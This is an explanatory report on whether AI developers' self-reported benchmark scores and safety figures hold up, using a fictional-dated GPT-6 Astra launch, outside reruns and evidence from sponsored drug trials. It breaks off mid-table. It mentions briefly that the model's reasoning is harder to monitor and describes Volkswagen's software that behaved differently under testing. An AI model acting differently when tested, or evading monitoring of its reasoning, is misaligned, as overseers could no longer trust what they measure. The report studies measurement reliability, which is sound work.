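# Independent and industry-produced data on AI: how far published figures can be trusted when developers have a stake

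## Who publishes figures about AI, and what does each publisher stand to gain?

People who buy, regulate or write about artificial intelligence (AI) models judge them largely by published figures, such as test scores, estimates of the computation behind a model, or revenue. Many of these figures come from developers, the companies that build and sell or release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Others come from outside organizations. Independent trackers collect, estimate or measure figures about models, while evaluators test particular models or review developers' claims about them. Most of these publishers have some conflict of interest, meaning they stand to gain or lose from the results they report. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, figures from most of these sources reached the public within days.

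### The figures for one model

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains forty rows of results. Most are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A score is self-reported when the model's own developer measures and publishes it. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems; 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks; and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games that the player has to work out without instructions. According to a note under the tables, each score is the highest the model reached at any effort setting (how long it could reason).

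ARC Prize, the foundation that owns the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra itself and published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the runs used different harnesses (the software, prompts, tools and limits within which a model takes a test). The 62.7% run used ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The 99.9% run used features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. With those features on, Astra scored 96.7% even at a reasoning effort of "none". The 99.9% run also cost less ($18,817) than the 62.7% run ($26,098).

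OpenAI had made its case for the second arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly under the standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both results, since the standard harness allows models to be compared on equal terms and the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Both numbers are correct, but OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9%, from the second arrangement, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large gain over 7.8%.

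Two rows in OpenAI's tables come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and ranks them by an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Astra scores 61.2 on that index, fourth of the six models in the table, although the page introduces it as the world's most intelligent. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) issued a revised index, and by 9 September it had revised the index again. On the newest version Astra scored 53, tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been almost level with it at launch. The company had swapped in harder tests. To make the index harder to game, it had also raised the share that rests on private questions or answers from 20% to 45%. Developers do not see this held-out material, so they cannot train or tune a model on it. Artificial Analysis said it had planned the changes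 for months and had delayed them to keep the index stable through recent launches. By late November its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the model at 57.

Epoch AI, a research non-profit, published a third ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked Astra first, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which places many benchmarks on one scale. On software engineering alone, Astra trailed 164 to 167, although OpenAI had called it the best model to date for that work.

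Epoch is also the source of the figure for Astra's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch's database, gives about 940 septillion (9.4 × 10^26) FLOP, the highest estimate for any model there. About half of the models Epoch counts as notable, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure. For Astra's training, the companies themselves published a count of chips. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells those chips, gave a similar number. Converting chips to operations requires multiplying the count by the speed of each chip, the length of the run and the fraction of that speed the chips achieved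 in practice. Epoch therefore labels its estimates as high or low precision. Its training compute figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it.

Developers report a model's test results and safety findings in a system card when they release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including how the model handles harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to trick it, and how dangerous its hacking skills are. OpenAI also reports unfavourable findings, such as that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In the card's change log, OpenAI records that on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

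Most readers got these figures from news reports, which varied in quality. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, led with the lower number on launch day. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* gives the number as chips in the headline but as server racks in the text, which would mean 72 times as many chips. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, produced new evidence by comparing archived copies of the announcement, and found that OpenAI had altered several scores within hours, mostly in Astra's favour, and had then reversed some of the changes. OpenAI said it was making fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate.

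### What the publishers have at stake

For a developer, scores are partly sales material. Forlini notes that a place at the top of a leaderboard can win customers and help recruit engineers. OpenAI may also offer shares in 2027, which gives it another reason to want a clear story about its models. Investors in private funding rounds see the same scores. Astra launched at two and a half times the current price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and buyers will pay that only if they believe Astra is much better.

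Regulation can instead give developers a reason to publish low figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties on the developer. A developer close to that threshold therefore gains from a low figure. Astra's estimate is more than ninety times the threshold, so no plausible error would change which side it falls on.

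A developer can both gain and lose by reporting that its model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for such risks. Because of that rating, OpenAI had to encrypt copies of the model, monitor the model's use of tools and pause internal projects that did not meet the new rules. The version it sells also refuses advanced security tasks that some customers would pay for. A lower rating would have spared the company much of this. But OpenAI also used the capability as a selling point, putting Astra's perfect ExploitBench score in the opening paragraph of its announcement.

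An older case shows how a developer can arrive at the low figure without misreporting anything. In the July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Chan re-examined OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological weapons. OpenAI had divided the task into five stages, and experts with access to the model did better at every one. It then treated the stages as five separate hypotheses and corrected for multiple testing, which made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter. It reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of a single task and that the combined improvement was significant. The correction is common and its use here is not evidence of intent, but OpenAI chose the method, and the result was more favorable to the company.

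Outside publishers have smaller stakes of other kinds. The table gives the usual pattern for each group; individual organisations differ.

| Publisher | What it measures | What it depends on | What it could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | Their own models, and sometimes rivals' | Sales and investors | Customers, staff, company value; costly safeguards or legal duties if a model looks dangerous |
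| Non-profit trackers and benchmark makers (Epoch AI, ARC Prize) | Benchmark scores, training compute, long-run trends | Grants, commissioned work, early access to models | Funding and access; attention when developers cite their tests; a name for accuracy |
| Commercial leaderboards (Artificial Analysis) | Scores, speed and price across many models | Paying customers and access to models | Business from being the ranking that others quote; trust, if developers can game it |
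| Evaluators (METR) | Dangerous capabilities, developers' safety claims | Developers' permission, plus grants or fees | Further access and work; credibility if they miss a danger |
| Government institutes (UK AI Security Institute) | Security and safety risks | Public money and developers' cooperation | Budget and influence on policy; good relations with an industry the government may want to attract |
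| Universities (Stanford) | Quality of benchmarks, transparency, effects on society | Research grants, some from industry; public data | Publications, future grants, jobs for researchers at developers |

Access to models appears repeatedly in the third column, and it is worth money. ARC Prize's table for Astra shows twelve runs of one model on one benchmark, and their listed costs total roughly $358,000. A small organisation may be able to run a test only if the developer gives it free computing credits. ARC Prize also had its results ready on launch day, which implies that it had the model before the public did.

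### Three meanings of "independent"

A publisher that calls a figure independent may be referring to who paid for the work, who controlled the measurement, or who controlled publication. Readers tend to assume the figure is independent in all three ways, but in the Astra case it was independent in only some of them.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and apparently told Epoch AI, which curated the problems, to keep the funding quiet until the day it unveiled o3, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI also had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Payment can influence which tests exist and which organisations survive, but it does not by itself determine a model's score. Control of the measurement affects the score more directly, because whoever has it chooses the model version, harness, effort setting and marking rule.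 OpenAI had this control over most of its own table and, on one health benchmark, over Anthropic's scores too, since it ran the Claude models itself. Artificial Analysis has it over the Intelligence Index, and its September revisions moved Astra from a tie with its predecessor to a tie for the lead.

Whoever controls publication decides whether a result appears, when it appears, and what appears alongside it. The system card includes robustness tests that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, but OpenAI controls the document. In the announcement, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the foundation has tested. In its own post about Astra, the foundation is also enthusiastic, but it says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had closed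 his briefing for reporters by welcoming them to the AGI era, Axios reported. Readers could find ARC Prize's reservation because the foundation was free to publish it.

Researchers who are independent on all of these counts may still have little to measure. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the system card gives barely any detail on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. They could criticise the documentation, but outsiders cannot rerun a test that OpenAI keeps internal. Evaluators who work with developers see more, but they may be less independent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding such work amid questions about the field's independence.

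### What a conflict of interest is evidence of

A publisher with a stake in a result is more likely to have made choices that favour it, but readers can tell whether a particular figure is wrong only by checking how it was produced. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark and got 59.1% and 52.0%, which was more favourable to OpenAI than the company's own result. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, OpenAI reported Astra slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.1% to 72.7%, while Artificial Analysis found it behind, 68% to 72%. Marking down every self-reported score would therefore have been right for DeepSWE and wrong for Terminal-Bench, though differences in set-up may account for both gaps.

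Chan, who is critical of developers' headlines, judged in 2024 that fraud was rare and that specific claims about benchmark performance were almost always correct. But Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" results for its Llama 4 model. Publishers with no stake can also make errors, as PC Gamer did with the server racks.

How much readers can check depends on what the publisher discloses. OpenAI had the same interest in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as in its hallucination rate of 4.2%. OpenAI named the harness for the ARC-AGI-3 score, and the benchmark's owner ran the test in two ways and published the costs, but readers have only OpenAI's figure for the hallucination rate.

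## How can a financial stake bias data when nobody falsifies it?

Anyone who measures a product must decide what to test, what to compare it with, which settings to use, when to stop, which results to publish and how to describe them. Each decision can bias the published figure in the publisher's favour, even if every number is accurate and everyone involved is honest. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of company-funded trials with other trials and, for some drugs, checked the published results against a regulator's files.

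### Where the bias enters

Companies influence the evidence first by choosing which questions to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as biased output, declined. Even sound pre-release research provides little evidence about what happens once people rely on the products.

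A company can also steer outside researchers without telling them what to find. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. The money helps their careers, and their methods spread. Makers of anti-arrhythmic drugs, which steady the heartbeat, funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe. In 1991 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government funded, found that such drugs increased deaths.

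A product looks better when it is tested against weaker competitors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that makers of psychiatric drugs tended to test them against less effective ones. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra had a similar effect because it compared models run in different harnesses.

The choice of statistical rules can also bias results. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, researchers at its owner, Meta, counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect.) Meta and a group of academics later studied the platform's influence on the 2020 US election, and corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The correction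 raised the p-value to 0.076, so they reported no significant effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that this result would still have counted as significant in the well-being study. The correction is defensible, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 biology study, but the concern is that companies may apply stricter rules when they test for harms than when they test for benefits.

The rule for when to stop collecting data can matter just as much. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold will give a false positive one time in twenty. A researcher who tests after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, will get a false positive about one time in five. For AI models, the equivalent choice is how many runs to average into a score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Anthropic averaged 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus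 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. Nothing suggests that it chose those numbers after seeing the scores, but readers can rule that out only if a developer commits to a number beforehand.

Companies also decide which results to publish. According to a WIRED report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* contrasts the alleged reluctance with OpenAI's published finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. That figure could be correct and still mislead if OpenAI withheld less favorable studies. The same problem arises on the leaderboard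 Chatbot Arena, where a developer could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score.

Finally, publishers choose how to describe their results. OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model although it ranked fourth on one index. Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, suggest that descriptions can favour a sponsor even when the measurements do not. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports larger benefits in the studies without company money. Yet 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies had conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

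### The evidence from medicine

The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

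Cochrane found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the evidence moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

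The reviewers also looked for an explanation in standard measures of study quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and whether they followed them to the end. Sponsored studies did not differ from the others on these measures, except that they more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who relied on these measures would have rated the sponsored studies as equal or slightly better. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies.

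These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that companies fund better drugs. Oostrom addressed this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth's Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a product appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Differences in dosage, trial length and the patients enrolled explained very little of this effect, though the data omit some features of trial design. Unpublished trials probably explained much more. Oostrom's estimates of their share range from about half to about 90%, depending on how many there were, with wide margins of error.

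*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used records from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to count the trials missing from journals. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register the relevant trials with the FDA, state their methods in advance and submit the results. The researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each one.

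| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but only 38 (51%) of all 74 trials, published or not, were positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. Eleven trials with negative or questionable results were published as positive, in papers that presented another, favourable result as the main one. Nine of these papers left out the disappointing result on the outcome chosen in advance, and two gave it less prominence. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

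### What registration changed

In 2005 leading medical journals began to publish trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. US law now requires registration of many trials within 21 days of the first enrolment and summary results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date (*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*). Registration lets outsiders see that a trial exists and notice if its results never appear. They can also check whether the researchers later switched the main outcome, because the original is on record.

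Reporting has improved since then, but problems remain. In a follow-up to the antidepressant study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journal articles accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much. Oostrom likewise found a smaller sponsorship effect among registered trials.

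*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a sharper change in 55 large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. None of the earlier trials was registered in advance, while all of the later ones were. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, which researchers could have presented as the main result if the trials had not been registered. Other things changed over the same period, including the supply of promising drugs, so registration may not account for the whole decline. Public money paid for most of this research, so selective reporting is not limited to commercially sponsored studies.

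Registration also needs enforcement. For one class of diabetes drugs, *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found posted results for 110 of the 124 completed trials that were legally required to report them, but for only 177 of the other 687. Company-funded trials were more likely to have posted results than trials without company funding.

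### What outside testers and auditors can catch

Another remedy is to have someone outside the company do the measuring. Euro NCAP has published standardised crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Manufacturers now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. They no longer control the comparison, the settings or the description of the result, but the ratings cover only the kinds of crash that Euro NCAP stages.

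Volkswagen exploited a similar limit in emissions testing. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during it. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not apply to ordinary driving. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and US regulators made the case public in 2015. Volkswagen committed fraud, but a carmaker that merely tuned its engines for the official test would also produce a gap between laboratory and road emissions, though a smaller one.

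Financial auditors can find problems that no external test would reveal, because they examine a company's own records. But the company usually pays them and supplies many of the documents. Ernst & Young approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. After earlier accounting scandals, the United States created a public board in 2002 to oversee auditors.

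### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outsiders can check a released AI model far more easily than a drug. A late-stage clinical trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, whereas ARC Prize's two headline runs of GPT-6 Astra cost less than $27,000 each. Anyone who can pay for access can repeat a public test within days, use the same settings for every model and publish the result. A developer that exaggerates such a score therefore risks being exposed quickly.

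Retesting does much less to correct selective publication. Outsiders cannot test a model that a developer has not released, inspect training data it keeps private or repeat its internal studies. They also cannot tell how many results it discarded before choosing one to publish. Turner and colleagues could compare 94% with 51% only because drug companies had to give the FDA their results, both good and bad. AI developers have no comparable duty to register every benchmark run in advance, so nobody can make the same calculation for AI, even though published AI scores are easier to check than published drug trials.

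### Industry ties in academic research

Many of the university researchers who could fill these gaps also depend on technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from large technology companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 had. Funding information was missing for another 118 professors, so the confirmed recipients made up 29% of the whole group.

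Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for a great deal of genuine research while steering money away from research on the harms of smoking. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because technology has brought large benefits, its harms are harder to trace, and no lawsuit has forced companies to release documents that would show what they intended. They do not accuse the companies of deliberate manipulation, but they note that Google itself has questioned critical research because a rival, Oracle, funded the group behind it.

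Later studies counted industry ties across more of the field. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 27.65% of papers about language processing had at least one industry-affiliated author, rising to more than a third in 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found, in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, that industry-funded research increasingly cites other industry-funded research.

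Social media research has a similar problem, since the platforms hold most of the data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, an author had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journals' disclosure rules would cover, but readers could identify a tie from only 20% of the papers. Ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work.

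Their broad definition includes past collaboration with a company's employees, and it counts a tie to one company even if the paper concerns another's platform. They cannot say whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose people who already shared theirs. They declare that a centre to which two of them belong has received money from Microsoft. None of these studies compares what funded and independent researchers found on the same question, as Oostrom did for drugs, so they are better evidence that bias could arise than of how large it is. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, has since raised similar doubts about the funding and staffing of AI evaluators.

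The 2020 election project has produced the most direct dispute. Meta and its academic partners had registered their plans in advance and cited this as an assurance that they had hidden nothing. But registration did not prevent Meta from changing the platform, and during the study period it introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. In a letter to *Science*, critics argued that changes to Facebook's algorithm had probably produced the results of one of the studies. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group, the study's researchers replied that the results "might have been different" under other changes but still held. A further response from critics, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that academics who rely on a platform's own categories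 and classifiers produce findings that others cannot replicate.

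## Do developers' published benchmark scores hold up when outsiders rerun the tests?

Outsiders who rerun a simple public benchmark usually get within a few points of the developer's score. The clearest evidence is Epoch AI's comparison of scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists can answer but most other people cannot. Comparisons across many benchmarks have found larger gaps, and on some harder tests the two scores have been far apart.

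### Eight models on one science test

Epoch took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the result of its own runs. All columns except the p-value are in percentage points.

| Model | Self-reported score | Epoch's score | Gap | Standard error | Gap needed for significance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 0.59 |
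| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.32 |

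Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed.

Epoch applied a z-test to each model, dividing the gap between the developer's score and its own by the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance. For GPT-5, the result is 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and no model got past 1. If OpenAI's score and Epoch's differed only by chance, a gap at least as large as GPT-5's would still occur 59% of the time. Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers used the trick of having a model answer each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

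The test is too weak to support much confidence in that conclusion. A single developer's score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the test to detect the gap. If a developer had inflated its score by 3 points, a test with a standard error of 2.7 would detect it only about one time in five. The largest gap, 2.8 points, was for Llama 4 Maverick, from the model family whose results Yann LeCun said Meta had "fudged". Nothing suggests that its GPQA score was among the fudged results, but a gap of that size is too small to show whether it was.

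Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test. Without Mistral, whose score was not self-reported, six of the seven developers published a higher figure than Epoch obtained. The average gap and its standard error, if the errors are independent, are:

Average gap = (1.2 + 1.7 − 0.2 + 2.8 + 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4) / 7 = 8.0 / 7 ≈ 1.1 points

Standard error = √(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 = √51.2 / 7 ≈ 1.0 point

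The average is therefore about 1.1 standard errors above zero (p ≈ 0.26), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 3.1 points. Counting how many self-reported scores exceed Epoch's, regardless of by how much, gives a similar result. If each were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, there would be about a 6% chance of at least six of the seven being higher. The data suggest but do not establish that self-reported scores are slightly inflated. They are better evidence against large inflation, since an average of 4 or 5 points would be hard to reconcile with them.

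This calculation's assumptions about error may be wrong. Testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, according to a newsletter from Epoch AI. Averaging removes much of the variation between runs. Most of the remaining standard error probably comes from uncertainty about how typical these 198 questions are. The developers used the same questions, so that part should largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. On the other hand, the z-test treats the developer's score as exact, although it too varies from run to run. Question-by-question results from both sides would allow a much more precise comparison.

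### Comparisons across many benchmarks

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) is much broader. Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), collected 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, each with a developer's score and an outsider's for the same model and test. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55), clearly more than the average gap on GPQA Diamond. American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly. The p-value for this comparison is 0.29 on the project's results page but 0.13 in Donahue's description of the project.

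The direction of the result is credible because it agrees with the small positive average in Epoch's data. The size is less certain. SPAR's *How We Built This* says that a language model matched model and benchmark names across three databases and helped to judge whether two scores came from comparable set-ups. If it paired a developer's run at high reasoning effort with an outsider's run at a lower one, the difference would look like over-reporting. Donahue's own audit found 27 methodological problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. The page also presents a 0.2-point gap on GPQA Diamond as typical of the average, although the average is 25 times as large.

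In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. The threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these differences may mean nothing, and the count does not show whether developers had the higher scores. Under a broader count of pairs reported by several parties, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold. Neither percentage estimates how many developers' scores are wrong.

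Missing documentation makes it hard to find out why a developer's score differs from an outsider's. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. They looked for the basic settings needed to repeat each test, such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the maximum length of its answers. Outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average, and developers reported none.

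### Why honest reruns differ

A difference in harness can easily account for a 5-point gap. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The developer MiniMax has reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between connecting to its model through MiniMax's own interface and through a standard one. The effect was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, where a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to The Next Web.

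GPQA Diamond leaves much less room for such effects, because the model needs no tools and answers with a single letter. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a significant difference on 198 questions. A match between outsiders' and developers' scores on this test is therefore weak evidence that their scores would match on more complicated ones.

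Mistakes by outsiders also tend to lower scores. Epoch tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, through several companies that host them. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and one ignored the requested level of reasoning. These faults affected newer models more, which are the ones outsiders most want to test. Such failures may explain some of the average gap between developers' and outsiders' scores.

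The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs open-weight models on its own servers instead of using the hosts. To check its set-up for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it reproduced the Chinese developer's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. On three other mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt. An outsider who didn't know about the prompt could have reported a gap as large as Donahue's average, even though Z.ai had done nothing wrong.

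Developers know which prompts suit their models, and they have little reason to publish results from the others. For embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search, *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most published scores were above the median for a range of plausible prompts. An outsider who picks a reasonable prompt will therefore usually get a lower score. The paper likens this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but notes that a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development.

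### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath benchmark. Other models solved about 2%. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark. On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own result for the released o3, about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

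ARC Prize, which had tested an earlier version of o3, described the public release as a different model tuned for chat and products, according to a news report republished by BusinessGhana. Every version on sale also used less computation than the one ARC Prize had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for cost and speed. OpenAI got its 25% score with what it called "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do a great deal of computation on each problem. Its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

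Epoch suggested that the questions might also have differed. Its test used 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180, on which a score of 25% is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180, a model that solved those 45 and failed every new problem would still score 15.5%, compared with the 10%, or about 29 correct answers, that Epoch found. On that assumption, the new questions cannot explain the whole gap. The model version, the computation or the harness must account for the rest, but no published test separates their effects.

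OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate for the system it tested, but customers could not buy that system. Epoch's figure was the better guide to the product they could buy, and it came out four months after the announcement.

### The revised scores for GPT-6 Astra

The archived copies of the Astra announcement that Forlini compared show which scores OpenAI changed, and when. Times are US Eastern.

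| Score | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
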